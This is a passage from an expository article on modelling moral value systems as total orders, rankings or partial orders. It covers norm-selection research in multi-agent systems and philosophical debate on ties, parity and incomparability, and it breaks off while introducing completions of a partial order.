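# Value systems as rankings of moral values: total orders, rankings, partial orders and the ban on cycles

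## Moral values, value systems and the vocabulary of orderings

A value system is a set of moral values and an ordering of them by importance. For example, it might contain freedom, safety and equality, with freedom ranked first. Psychologists and sociologists use value systems to describe what people and cultures care about. Computer scientists use them to build software that takes ethics into account, for instance when selecting a community's rules. The ordering can take several mathematical forms, which differ in whether two values may be equally important and whether some pairs may be left uncompared. Work on these forms draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one, and on a philosophical debate about whether every pair of values can be compared.

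### What a moral value is

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) lists ten definitions of "value", which differ on whether a value is a belief, a conception, a principle or a conviction. There is more agreement that values concern which actions or outcomes are desirable, for an individual or a group, and that people use them to guide what they do. The psychologist Milton Rokeach, in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite.

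A preference is a value when it rests on a belief about what is desirable. The encyclopedia entry *Social Values and Norms* gives the example of a preference for a fair distribution of rewards, and contrasts it with a preference for vanilla over chocolate ice cream, which is only a liking. Values are more general than norms, which are rules that oblige, permit or prohibit an action, usually in a particular situation. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) points out that honesty, for example, is relevant at work, in sport and among strangers. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) give the example of a funeral, where the convention of wearing dark clothes is a norm that promotes the value of respect.

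These descriptions are too loose for a computer model. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) characterises a moral value by two functions that each map an action to a number from −1 to 1. One gives the praiseworthiness of performing the action, the other that of skipping it. The product of the two numbers cannot be positive, so no action can be praiseworthy both to perform and to skip. In the paper's running example, agents walking between two points find garbage in the way. Under civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and skipping it scores 0, since the garbage is not the agent's own. Under timeliness, cleaning it up scores −0.5 and skipping it scores 0.5, because cleaning takes time.

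From these judgements they compute promotion, the degree from −1 to 1 to which a norm serves a value or, if negative, harms it. For an obligation, promotion is half the difference between the two scores. Obliging agents to clean up garbage in their way therefore has a promotion of (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 for civility and (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5 for timeliness. Timeliness may be a less obvious moral value, but Serramia and colleagues relate it to achievement, which psychologists list among human values. Models of this kind generally count as a value any standard that a person or society uses to judge actions.

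### Why a list of values is not enough

The garbage example contains a conflict that the list "civility, timeliness" does not resolve. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who works on legal argument, illustrates the same problem with a dispute about taxes in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. One side wants to raise taxes to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its intended effect, and each regards both equality and enterprise as good. They have the same list of values and agree on the facts, but disagree only about which value matters more.

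Rokeach had built this comparison into the notion of a value system thirty years earlier. The *Values* entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reproduces his definition of a value system as an enduring organisation of such beliefs "along a continuum of relative importance". He applied the idea to politics with two values, freedom and equality. According to the abstract of *Values in Presidential Inaugural Addresses*, his model holds that socialism emphasises both, capitalism endorses freedom and rejects equality, communism does the reverse, and fascism rejects both. Socialists may place freedom and equality close together near the top of their values, and fascists may place them close together near the bottom, so telling the two groups apart requires comparing freedom and equality with other values as well as with each other.

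The psychologist Shalom Schwartz made importance a defining feature of values in general. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) distinguishes ten basic personal values, among them security, benevolence, achievement and tradition, and holds that each person's values form an ordered system of priorities that characterises them. Almost any action affects more than one value, so the trade-off between competing values guides behaviour. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. If so, people notice their values mainly when the order among them matters.

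Computer models of ethical reasoning adopted the same idea. Bench-Capon starts from an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and the attacks between them, and labels each argument with the value it promotes. Preferences between values define an audience. An attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. For example, an argument for lower taxes that promotes enterprise defeats an argument for higher taxes that promotes equality if the audience puts enterprise above equality, but not if it puts equality first. There can be as many audiences as orderings of the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) keep this arrangement in *Value-based argumentation*.

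Research on norms in multi-agent systems (societies of interacting software agents, or of agents and people) turned the idea into a compact formal object. A value system is a pair

⟨V, ⪰⟩

where V is a non-empty set of moral values and ⪰ is a relation between them. The expression v ⪰ w means that v is at least as important as w. Nothing in the pair fixes whose values they are. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, use it both for a single citizen and for the society that results from combining many citizens. Osman and d’Inverno allow groups that mix humans and artificial agents to hold values. It can describe a machine by itself, too: Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review earlier work on an agent that learns by trial and error to pursue its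 own goals while abiding by an ordered set of values.

### Properties of relations

A relation here is anything that can hold, or fail to hold, between a first thing and a second. A few properties determine what kind of ordering the relation ⪰ is.

- A relation is reflexive if everything stands in it to itself. "Weighs at least as much as" is reflexive, since any suitcase weighs at least as much as itself.
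- A relation is irreflexive if nothing stands in it to itself. "Is a parent of" is irreflexive.
- A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. "Is older than" is transitive. "Is a friend of" is not, as anyone who has hosted a party knows.
- A relation is total if, for any two things, it holds in at least one direction. "Was born no later than" is total, because it holds one way or the other for any two people. "Is a descendant of" is not total, since most pairs of people are not in the same line of descent. Economists usually say "complete" for "total".
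- A relation is antisymmetric if it never holds in both directions between two different things. Among the houses on one street, "has a number no higher than" is antisymmetric as long as no two houses share a number. "Was born no later than" is not, because two people can be born at the same moment.

The relation ⪰ combines two judgements that are worth separating. One is strict preference, written ≻, and the other is a tie, written ~:

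v ≻ w when v ⪰ w holds and w ⪰ v does not;

v ~ w when v ⪰ w and w ⪰ v both hold.

If neither v ⪰ w nor w ⪰ v holds, the ordering has a gap at that pair. A gap may reflect ignorance or a conviction that the two values are incomparable, meaning that neither matters more and they do not matter equally. The formalism does not represent the reason for the gap.

It is easy to confuse ⪰ with ≻, even in published work. Serramia and colleagues describe their ranking of values as irreflexive, transitive and total, while also letting values tie. These requirements contradict each other. If v ~ w, then v ⪰ w and w ⪰ v, so transitivity gives v ⪰ v, which irreflexivity forbids. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) gives a consistent definition, in which ⪰ is reflexive, transitive and total. The strict relation ≻ is irreflexive,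 because no value is more important than itself.

The 2023 description mentions irreflexivity to rule out cycles, which are chains of strict preference that return to their start, but transitivity of ⪰ is enough to rule them out. If someone held freedom ≻ safety, safety ≻ equality and equality ≻ freedom, the first two judgements would give freedom ⪰ safety and safety ⪰ equality, and so freedom ⪰ equality by transitivity. This contradicts equality ≻ freedom, which means that freedom ⪰ equality does not hold. Modelling values with a transitive ordering therefore excludes cycles, whether or not the people being modelled avoid them.

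### Total orders, rankings and partial orders

A total order ranks every pair of values, with no ties. Formally, the relation ⪰ is reflexive, transitive, total and antisymmetric, so the values form a single line. For example, when Osman and d'Inverno worked with doctors at a Barcelona hospital on four principles of medical ethics, the three doctors in the discussion agreed on a strict order: justice first, then non-maleficence (not causing harm), then autonomy, then beneficence.

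A ranking, also called a weak order or total preorder, is defined like a total order but without requiring antisymmetry. Every pair of values is still comparable, but two different values may tie. Tied values form a tier in which all matter equally, and the tiers are ordered by strict preference.

A partial order also drops totality, so some pairs of values may not be comparable. In mathematics, a partial order is normally antisymmetric, which excludes ties between different values, and a relation that is only reflexive and transitive is called a preorder. The "partial order" of Serramia and colleagues (2018) permits both ties and incomparable values, so it is strictly a preorder. This looser sense is convenient for values, because a person may well consider two values equal while having no settled view about how a third compares. Serramia and colleagues also call a pair incomparable when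 the authority setting the norms cannot assess which value it prefers, or whether it prefers them equally, so their "incomparable" is closer to a gap in the authority's assessment.

Freedom, safety and equality are enough to show the differences.

| Ordering | Properties of ⪰ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total order | reflexive, transitive, total, antisymmetric | freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality |
| Ranking | reflexive, transitive, total | freedom ~ safety, and both ≻ equality |
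| Partial order | reflexive, transitive | freedom ≻ equality and safety ≻ equality, with no comparison between freedom and safety |

The example ranking and the example partial order differ only in how they treat freedom and safety. In the ranking, someone has judged that the two matter equally, whereas in the partial order nobody has made any judgement about them, which is not the same as a tie. If freedom ties with safety and safety ties with equality, then freedom ties with equality. Missing judgements may not carry over in this way. A person may be unable to compare safety with either freedom or equality and still be sure that freedom matters more than equality.

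Every total order is a ranking with no ties, and every ranking is a partial order that leaves no pair undecided, so each kind of ordering allows more value systems than the one before. Three values have 6 possible total orders and 13 possible rankings: the 6 total orders, 3 with two values tied at the top, 3 with two tied at the bottom, and 1 with all three tied. If pairs may also be left undecided, there are 29 possible partial orders. The literature has used all three kinds. Serramia and colleagues moved from partial orders in 2018 to rankings in 2020, chiefly because a ranking leaves no pair undecided.

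### Ordering values and ordering actions

People seldom choose directly between freedom and safety. They choose between policies, rules or actions, and ordering these requires an account of how each option bears on each value, as well as an ordering of the values. Serramia and colleagues give an example with two values and three norms. The first value is strictly more important than the second. One norm supports the first value, and the other two support the second. Their method places the norm supporting the first value on top and leaves the other two tied, so a total order of the values produces a ranking of the norms with a tie.

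The option that best serves the top value also does not always come first. In the garbage example, where civility ranks above timeliness, Serramia and colleagues compare obligations to clean up the garbage in one's way and to clean up all the garbage one can see. The broader obligation does more for civility, 0.5 against 0.4, but harms timeliness twice as much, −1 against −0.5. They give civility twice the weight of timeliness, so the narrower obligation scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the broader one 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and their method selects the narrower. Different weights could reverse the result even with civility still on top.

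Some papers use "value system" for the ordering of the alternatives. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) ranks the alternatives separately for each value, from least to most aligned with that value, and calls the set of these rankings a grounding. An agent's value system is a further ranking of the same alternatives, derived from the grounding. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the definition to whole courses of action and expresses the importance of the values separately, as numerical weights. Under this usage, two agents who weigh freedom and safety somewhat differently have the same value system if they rank every alternative alike, although they may have different ones under the definition ⟨V, ⪰⟩.

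Conversely, people can rank values the same way and still disagree about laws, which is probably the more common source of confusion in practice. Abia Alonso and colleagues observe that many people associate security with gun control, while others associate it with being able to defend themselves with a gun. One person from each group could put security first, agree on the order of every other value, and still want opposite laws.

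## Choosing between a total order, a ranking and a partial order

A research group based mainly in Barcelona has used all three orderings for nearly the same task. A regulator has a list of candidate norms, some of which conflict with or duplicate each other, and wants to enact the combination that best serves a society's moral values. The group ordered the values with a total order in 2017, a partial order in 2018, and a ranking from 2020 onwards. The change from a partial order to a ranking is the more debatable of the two, because it requires the regulator to compare every pair of values.

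### Total orders

Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, assume without explaining why that a society's values form a total order with no ties. Their running example is border control at an airport, in a society that prefers free movement to safety. One candidate norm lets every passenger cross the border without formalities, which supports free movement. Four others require some or all passengers to register a passport or fill in a form, which supports safety.

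To compare sets of norms, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues convert the total order into utilities, which are numbers expressing how much each value counts. A value's utility is 1 plus the sum of the utilities of all less important values, so safety gets 1 and free movement, ranked above it, gets 2. A third value above both would get 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The total order fully determines these numbers, but a regulator who thinks free movement and safety are equally important has to put one of them first, and that value then counts twice as much as the other.

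Luo, Meyer and Knobbout (2017), in *Towards a Framework for Predicting Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems*, also use a strict total order, but to predict opportunism. Opportunistic behaviour exploits another party's ignorance to serve one's own values at the expense of theirs, as when someone sells a cup they know is broken. In the model, an agent compares the states of the world before and after an action by looking only at the most important value that changed. The agent prefers the new state if the action promotes that value and the old state if the action demotes it.

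Luo and colleagues don't argue for the total order, but their comparison rule depends on it. Suppose that freedom and safety tie at the top of an agent's values, and that an action promotes freedom and demotes safety. Then no single value is the most important of those that changed, so the agent cannot use the rule to decide which state it prefers. The same happens if the agent has never compared freedom with safety.

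One way to keep the total order is to merge tied values into one, such as "freedom and safety". This loses information in a model where a value either holds in a state or does not, because the merged value holds only when both parts do. In a society that has neither freedom nor safety, an action that secured only freedom would leave the merged value unfulfilled. An agent with no other values at stake would then be indifferent to the action, even though an agent that cares about freedom should welcome it.

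### The partial order of 2018

In 2018 Serramia and colleagues allowed two values to be tied or unrelated. The regulator describes the society's preferences as a graph, with an arrow from a more important value to a less important one and a plain line between tied values. Two values are unrelated if no path connects them. The method then needs a utility for each value, as in 2017, and the calculation involves chance in two places.

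The method breaks ties at random. Suppose that v₁ ties with v₄ and is more important than v₃. The method first adds the missing judgement that v₄ is also more important than v₃, which follows from transitivity. It then tosses a fair coin to decide whether v₁ or v₄ comes first, and replaces the line between them with an arrow. Serramia and colleagues break ties so that no two sets of values come out equal, and they use even odds to be fair to both values. The procedure is fair on average, but each run treats one of two equally important values as strictly more important. With three tied values, three independent tosses would produce a cycle one time in four, so the tosses would have to be coordinated.

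The second use of chance is in the utilities themselves:

u(v) = ε(v) + Σ u(w), summing over the values w immediately below v.

Here ε(v) is a random number greater than 0 and at most 1, drawn separately for each value. A value w is immediately below v if it is less important than v and no third value lies between them. If the coin puts v₁ above v₄ and the random numbers average one half, the expected utilities of v₃, v₄ and v₁ are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The expected difference between the tied values v₁ and v₄ therefore equals that between v₄ and v₃, although only the second difference reflects a judgement by the regulator.

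Gaps cause a larger distortion. Take a regulator who is sure that freedom matters more than equality but cannot compare safety with either. The formula gives

u(equality) = ε₁,

u(freedom) = ε₂ + ε₁,

u(safety) = ε₃.

Freedom always ranks above equality, as it should, but safety's position depends on the values drawn for ε. Serramia and colleagues do not specify a distribution for ε. If the three numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, safety comes last whenever ε₃ is smaller than ε₁, which has probability 1/2. It comes first when ε₃ exceeds ε₁ + ε₂. If ε₃ equals t, ε₁ + ε₂ is below t with probability t²/2, and averaging this over t from 0 to 1 gives 1/6. Safety lands between the other two with the remaining probability of 1/3.

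| Resulting order | Probability |
|---|---|
| safety ≻ freedom ≻ equality | 1/6 |
| freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality | 1/3 |
| freedom ≻ equality ≻ safety | 1/2 |

A neutral lottery would give safety a probability of 1/3 for each of the three positions. When the regulator has no opinion about safety, the formula tends to put it low, because freedom's utility includes equality's, whereas safety has no value below it to add to its own. The effect grows as the regulator makes more judgements about other values. If prosperity is added below equality, and safety remains unrelated to all three, the probability that safety comes first falls from 1/6 to 1/24, even though the regulator has made no new judgement about safety. The lottery is even only in special cases, for example when two unrelated values have exactly the same values below them.

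The draw can determine policy. In the 2018 version of the airport example, the norm that opens the border promotes free movement fully and demotes safety fully, and the other four norms do the reverse. If the regulator left the two values uncompared and considered nothing else, the method would open the border when free movement got the larger number and impose checks when safety did, so running it again could reverse the decision.

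Some of this arbitrariness would remain even if the order had no gaps. Suppose there are only two values, the regulator has put freedom above equality, and the choice is between one norm that fully promotes freedom and two norms that fully promote equality. The first option is worth ε₁ + ε₂ and the second 2ε₁, so the single norm is chosen only when ε₂ is larger than ε₁, which happens half the time. The order is complete, but chance still decides the outcome because it sets the distance between the two values. Replacing partial orders with rankings would not have fixed this unless the group had also dropped the random numbers.

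Computing time does not seem to have been the problem. Serramia and colleagues tested the method on artificial societies, randomly deciding for each pair of values whether one was preferred, they were tied or they were unrelated. With 5,000 candidate norms, the median time to find the best set was about 227 seconds, compared with 199 seconds when the program ignored values. With 500 norms, there was no difference.

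### Why the group moved to rankings

Serramia and colleagues chose rankings in 2020 as the least restrictive kind of ordering that leaves no pair of values undecided. They also called the 2018 utilities arbitrary because these can favour a value that many norms support over a more important value that few norms support, which is a different reason from the one above.

A year later, the group's Marc Serramia objects to partial orders in his doctoral thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021). He observes that earlier models used total orders without discussing why. He prefers rankings, which are more flexible than total orders but stricter than partial orders, because a partial order would require "arbitrary assumptions" about the values it leaves unrelated. Serramia and colleagues repeated this argument almost word for word in 2023.

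Another airport example in the thesis illustrates the gain in flexibility over total orders. It has four candidate norms. One permits people to cross the border freely and another prohibits scanning their bags, and both promote free movement. The other two promote safety by requiring people to show a passport and requiring bag scans. The regulator cannot permit free crossing while requiring passports, or prohibit bag scans while requiring them.

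If free movement is more important, the method of Serramia Amoros selects the two permissive norms, and if safety is more important, it selects the two restrictive ones. If the values tie, these two combinations and two compromises are all equally good. In one compromise, people cross freely but have their bags scanned, and in the other, they show a passport but keep their bags closed. Under a total order, neither compromise could be best, since one value always outranks the other. The coin toss of 2018 would also have excluded both compromises, because it converts every tie into a strict preference before choosing the norms.

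The case against partial orders is also sound, at least for methods that give each value a single number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the numbers always produce a ranking, even if the regulator didn't have one in mind. Such a method therefore has to settle how to rank any pair of values that a partial order leaves unranked.

The problem remains without the random numbers. Serramia and colleagues used a fixed formula in 2023 that gives each value 1 plus the sum of the numbers given to all the values below it. For the regulator with no view on safety, freedom would get 2, and equality and safety would get 1 each. The result is the same every time, but it makes safety equal to equality and less important than freedom, and the regulator believes neither. The 2020 method, which compares norms tier by tier, has the same difficulty because a value that is not ranked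 against freedom or equality does not belong to any tier.

### Between a total order and a partial order

Whether rankings are stricter than partial orders depends on what "partial order" means. Serramia Amoros defines a partial order as reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric but not total. Every ranking is total, so no ranking is a partial order under this definition. The usual textbook definition also counts total orders as partial orders, but it excludes rankings with ties.

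There are two ways to make every ranking a partial order. One is to allow ties in partial orders, as the 2018 model did. The other is to look only at the strict part of each ordering, which records which values are more important than others but doesn't distinguish ties from gaps. Three values then have 19 strict partial orders instead of 29 partial orders, and 13 of the 19 come from rankings. The total falls because orderings that differ only in their ties and gaps now count as one. For example, an ordering in which all three values tie and one in which nobody has compared any of them both have an empty strict part.

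In each of the six strict partial orders that are not rankings, as in the earlier example, one value is more important than another and the third is unrelated to both. There are six because any of the three values can be the more important one, which leaves two choices for the less important one.

A ranking cannot express this pattern. If safety tied with both freedom and equality to represent the regulator's uncertainty, freedom and equality would also tie, which contradicts the only judgement the regulator made. A ranking that keeps freedom above equality has to place safety above freedom, level with freedom, between freedom and equality, level with equality, or below equality.

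For any number of values, a partial order has the structure of a ranking exactly when it contains no case of a ≻ b with c unrelated to both. Without this pattern, whenever one value is unrelated to a second and the second to a third, the first and third are also unrelated. The values then fall into groups with no strict preference inside them, and the groups form a line, exactly like the tiers of a ranking. A builder who is unsure whether a ranking will be adequate can therefore look for cases of this pattern in what people say. They are likely to be common when someone has firm views about a few familiar values and none about the others.

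The number of possible value systems grows quickly with the number of values. The number of rankings is the sum, over every possible top tier, of the number of rankings of the remaining values. Ten values, the number in Schwartz's list of basic personal values, have 3,628,800 total orders and 102,247,563 rankings, so allowing ties gives about 28 times as many possible value systems. No comparably simple rule gives the number of strict partial orders, but four values have 219 of them, compared with 75 rankings and 24 total orders.

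Anyone who implements these definitions could also be misled by the 2023 paper by Serramia and colleagues, which mistakenly describes rankings as irreflexive. Serramia Amoros had already made the same mistake in the third chapter of his thesis, although he defines a ranking correctly in the fourth. If "total" covers only pairs of different values, a relation that is irreflexive, transitive and total is a strict total order. A programmer who checked the regulator's input against this description would then reject every ranking that contains a tie, and so return to the model that the group had abandoned after 2017.

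### Who fills the gaps

When a ranking is required, whoever fills it in has to make the arbitrary choice that the algorithm would otherwise make. The regulator who is sure only that freedom matters more than equality still has no view about safety, but now has to put it in one of the five positions. With the weights of 2023, safety would count twice as much as freedom in the highest position and a quarter as much in the lowest.

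This arrangement lets the regulator see the choice being made, and the same ranking always leads to the same weights. Citizens who object to safety being placed last can ask the regulator to defend the decision, whereas nobody could defend the value of ε₃ in 2018. If a model is going to guide legislation, it seems better to have an accountable person fill the gaps than a random number generator.

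The drawback is that a completed ranking does not show which comparisons somebody made. A regulator who has judged free movement and safety equally important enters a tie, but a regulator who has no opinion and needs to enter something might do the same. In the thesis example, both would receive the same four combinations of norms, described as equally good. That description is accurate for the first regulator, but the second has no basis for it and might discover after some thought that safety matters much more.

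Serramia and colleagues made a similar criticism of numerical methods in 2020. They argued that a decision maker may know that a norm promotes a value without being able to say by how much, and that turning qualitative information into numbers risks errors and biases. Their method therefore recorded only whether a norm promotes a value. The same worry applies to comparisons between values. A person may know that freedom matters more than equality without being able to say where safety ranks, and if required to rank it, may give an answer they would not stand by.

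This difficulty does not arise directly in the group's papers, because they start from a finished value system. Serramia and colleagues mention that a society might negotiate its value system or compute it from individual ones, but in 2023 they assume it is already known. Totality is a more demanding requirement when the ranking has to be obtained from real people than when it is given. Ten values form 45 pairs, and the respondent has to endorse the answer for every pair, including those inferred by transitivity.

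The regulator may never need many of those answers. If the only decision is between two incompatible norms, one serving freedom and the other serving equality equally well, and neither affects safety, the regulator can choose without any view on safety. This is a reason to doubt that value systems in general should have to be total, although it is reasonable to require totality when a method needs weights or tiers as input. Methods that allow gaps can leave a comparison unsettled until a decision depends on it.

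A builder can get most of the benefit of both a partial order and a ranking by keeping one of each. The partial order records only the comparisons people have made, including ties they have deliberately affirmed. The ranking, called a completion, preserves all of those comparisons and fills the gaps, with a note of who filled each gap and why. The selection method runs on the completion. If someone later disputes the result, they can check the partial order to see whether the dispute concerns a judgement people made or one the builder added so that the program would run.

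## Deciding whether two unordered values are tied or incomparable

A regulator may leave freedom and safety unordered for one of four reasons. The regulator may think they matter equally, or may not know which matters more. "Matters more" may be too vague to apply clearly here, just as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. Or the two values may be incomparable.

The model should contain a tie in the first case and a gap in the other three. The gaps need different handling, because someone who doesn't know which value matters more might find out, but research can't help if there is no answer. Unfortunately, "I can't choose between them" is a natural thing to say in all four cases.

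### The small-improvement argument

The best-known way to tell whether two values are tied or incomparable comes from Joseph Raz, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a small improvement to the legal career, perhaps higher pay, would make it better than the musical one. Raz thinks it would not, because the choice may remain as hard as before. The careers were therefore not equally good to begin with.

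Chang named this the small-improvement argument in *The possibility of parity* (2002). Its general form concerns two options, A and B, and a slightly improved version of A, called A+.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

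The conclusion follows from transitivity. Suppose A and B were equally good. Then A+ ⪰ A and A ⪰ B would give A+ ⪰ B. If B ⪰ A+ also held, A ⪰ B and B ⪰ A+ would give A ⪰ A+, which contradicts step 2. So A+ would be strictly better than B, which contradicts step 3. Anyone who models preferences with a transitive ⪰ has to accept this reasoning but may still reject one of the premises.

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares an adventurous career with a secure one whose salary varies continuously. The secure career is better if its salary is very high, and the adventurous career is better if that salary is very low. In between, there may be a range of salaries where neither career seems better. If the two were equally good at a salary of 50,000, the secure career would be better at 50,001 and worse at 49,999, so at most one salary can produce an exact tie. Piggins and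 Salles (2007) use the same construction for two job candidates, holding the quality of one candidate's research fixed and varying the quality of his teaching.

A builder should therefore be cautious when people describe two options as equally good, since an exact balance would usually be a coincidence. A tie can still be deliberate, for instance if a legislature decides to give two values equal standing.

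### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

The argument's first and third premises state that neither option is better, but a person's hesitation shows only that they haven't judged either one better. Perhaps the legal career is in fact better, and the person doesn't know enough about the two careers, or about how to weigh them, to see it. On this reading, one of the three usual relations always holds. Ignorance is a plausible explanation for hesitation between careers, whose outcomes are hard to predict, but it is less plausible when someone knows both options thoroughly.

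*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague words such as "better than". If "better than" is vague, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one. But the careers are incomparable only if it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good.

Broome argues that incomparability and vagueness exclude each other. Suppose there is a range of salaries at which it is false that either career is better. It seems implausible that this range has a sharp upper edge, where one unit of salary makes the difference. Near the edge, it should be neither true nor false that the secure career is better, and still false that the adventurous one is. Broome rules this out with his collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that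 x is better than y, then x is better than y. By this principle, the secure career is better near the edge, so the edge would have to be sharp. If the edges are vague, the whole range must therefore be vague.

Broome defends the principle with an example about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose it is false that Wye is a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe is greater than Wye. The next suburb should clearly be named after Exe, and Broome infers that Exe must be the greater Australian. One can accept the choice but not the inference, because it may be reason enough that Exe has an arguable claim to be greater and Wye has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have produced counterexamples to the principle. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version designed to avoid the most common type. So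 the case for replacing all incomparability with vagueness is unproven, though vagueness remains a good explanation of many individual gaps.

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the two careers are incomparable. Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds, but thinks a fourth may hold, which she calls parity. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be "on a par" in creativity. Chang asks us to imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, so if a small difference of this kind can never turn comparability into incomparability, Mozart must also be comparable with every other sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

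This chain resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable with" in the same way. The objection seems strong, because the principle about small differences is most persuasive for a single step, but the argument needs it to hold for every step.

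The pair ⟨V, ⪰⟩ represents both parity and incomparability as a gap, so a builder can often leave this dispute open. Recording whether a gap might close is more useful. Sen (2017), in *Reason and Justice*, calls a gap tentative if more information or thought might close it, and assertive if the gap is the conclusion of the reasoning. The table applies this distinction to the four reasons.

| Reason for not ordering two options | Would a small improvement decide the choice? | What might settle it? | What to record |
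|---|---|---|---|
| They are equally good | Yes | Already settled | A tie |
| The person does not know | Usually not | Information or reflection | A tentative gap |
| The comparison is vague | Usually not | A sharper definition of "better" | A gap, with the wording used |
| They are incomparable or on a par | Usually not | Nothing | An assertive gap |

### Applying the argument to values

One can slightly improve an option, such as a career or a border rule, or the amount of a value that an option provides, but not a value itself, such as freedom. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) accordingly holds that incomparability applies most naturally to the things that bear values, not to the values themselves.

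Chang also doubts that values have an order of importance in the abstract. Whether accomplishment matters more than pleasure depends on what one thinks makes a life go well. Even human life does not outrank a good meal in every choice. An emergency doctor who could efficiently save lives for 20 hours a day, but works only 16 and spends some of the other four hours on fine meals, has not misjudged the value of life.

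If Chang is right, a value system should come with a stated purpose. There may be no answer to whether freedom matters more than safety, but there is an answer to which should count for more in a particular airport's rules. Stating the purpose may remove some gaps in the ranking before anyone has to decide whether the values are tied or incomparable.

Two values can be comparable even if they have no common unit. Chang reserves the word "incommensurable" for values that no single scale can measure, and points out that such values can still be ranked by priority. Sen similarly notes that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose a banana without finding a unit that measures both.

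The small-improvement argument can still test whether two values are tied, by comparing options that promote them. Suppose a regulator says freedom and safety tie and ranks comfort below both. One norm fully promotes freedom and another fully promotes safety. The builder then changes the first norm so that it also fully promotes comfort. The formula that Serramia and colleagues used in 2023 gives comfort a weight of 1 and the other two values a weight of 2 each, so the first norm wins by 3 to 2. A regulator who still cannot choose does not regard freedom and safety as tied in the sense that the formula requires.

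The builder should then move the extra comfort to the safety norm. If the values tie, whichever norm has the extra comfort should win both times. If the freedom norm wins both times, freedom matters more, at least for norms like these. If the builder still hesitates both times, that suggests the values are incomparable. The added benefit has to be small, because a large one could decide the choice even between options that are not tied.

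### Choosing with the gap left open

Economists have long worked with gaps in preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory represents preferences by numbers and assumes that any two alternatives are comparable. Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without that assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) say one reason to allow gaps in social choice theory too is that people may be intrinsically indecisive.

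A gap need not prevent a decision. Sen distinguishes two standards that an option might meet:

- an option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option;
- an option is maximal if no available option is better.

Every optimal option is maximal. In a ranking the converse also holds, because if no option is better than x, then by totality x is at least as good as every option. If two options are incomparable, both can be maximal without either being optimal.

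Sen's example is a man named Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks Ashraf may reason as carefully as possible and still not rank these outcomes, even as equally bad. Ashraf can still judge both better than the destruction of all of Iraq. If all three outcomes are possible, he has reason to choose either of the first two and reject the third.

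The same reasoning applies to the regulator who puts freedom above equality and has no view on safety. Suppose three norms each serve a different one of these values, all equally well, and the regulator can enact only one. The norms serving freedom and safety are maximal, but the one serving equality is not. The regulator can choose either maximal norm without pretending to have compared freedom with safety. If the safety norm turns out to be illegal, the freedom norm becomes optimal and the missing comparison no longer matters.

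Chang does not accept that maximality is enough to justify a choice. She thinks that some positive relation must hold between the options, and she counts parity as one. On this view, a person can justifiably choose either of two careers that are on a par, but not either of two that are incomparable. Sen answers such demands with the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. Choosing either haystack would have been more reasonable than starving. Sen seems to be right in cases where doing nothing is one of the worse options, as it was for the donkey.

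Repeated choices cause a more practical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who picks a musical career over a legal one, later switches to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a musical career slightly worse than the first. If each new option is incomparable with the one it replaces, maximality permits every step, yet the person ends up with a worse career than they started with. Broome responds that someone who has chosen music over law should stick to that choice unless they repudiate it.

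Software can make a similar commitment by recording how it filled a gap and filling it the same way next time. Any fixed completion of the ordering of the careers would block the sequence, provided the person moves only to careers that the completion ranks at least as high as the current one. To allow both switches, a completion would have to rank the final career at least as high as the first, but every completion preserves the judgement that the final career is worse.

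### Using all the completions

If freedom matters more than equality and safety is unrelated to both, there are five completions, one for each position that safety can take.

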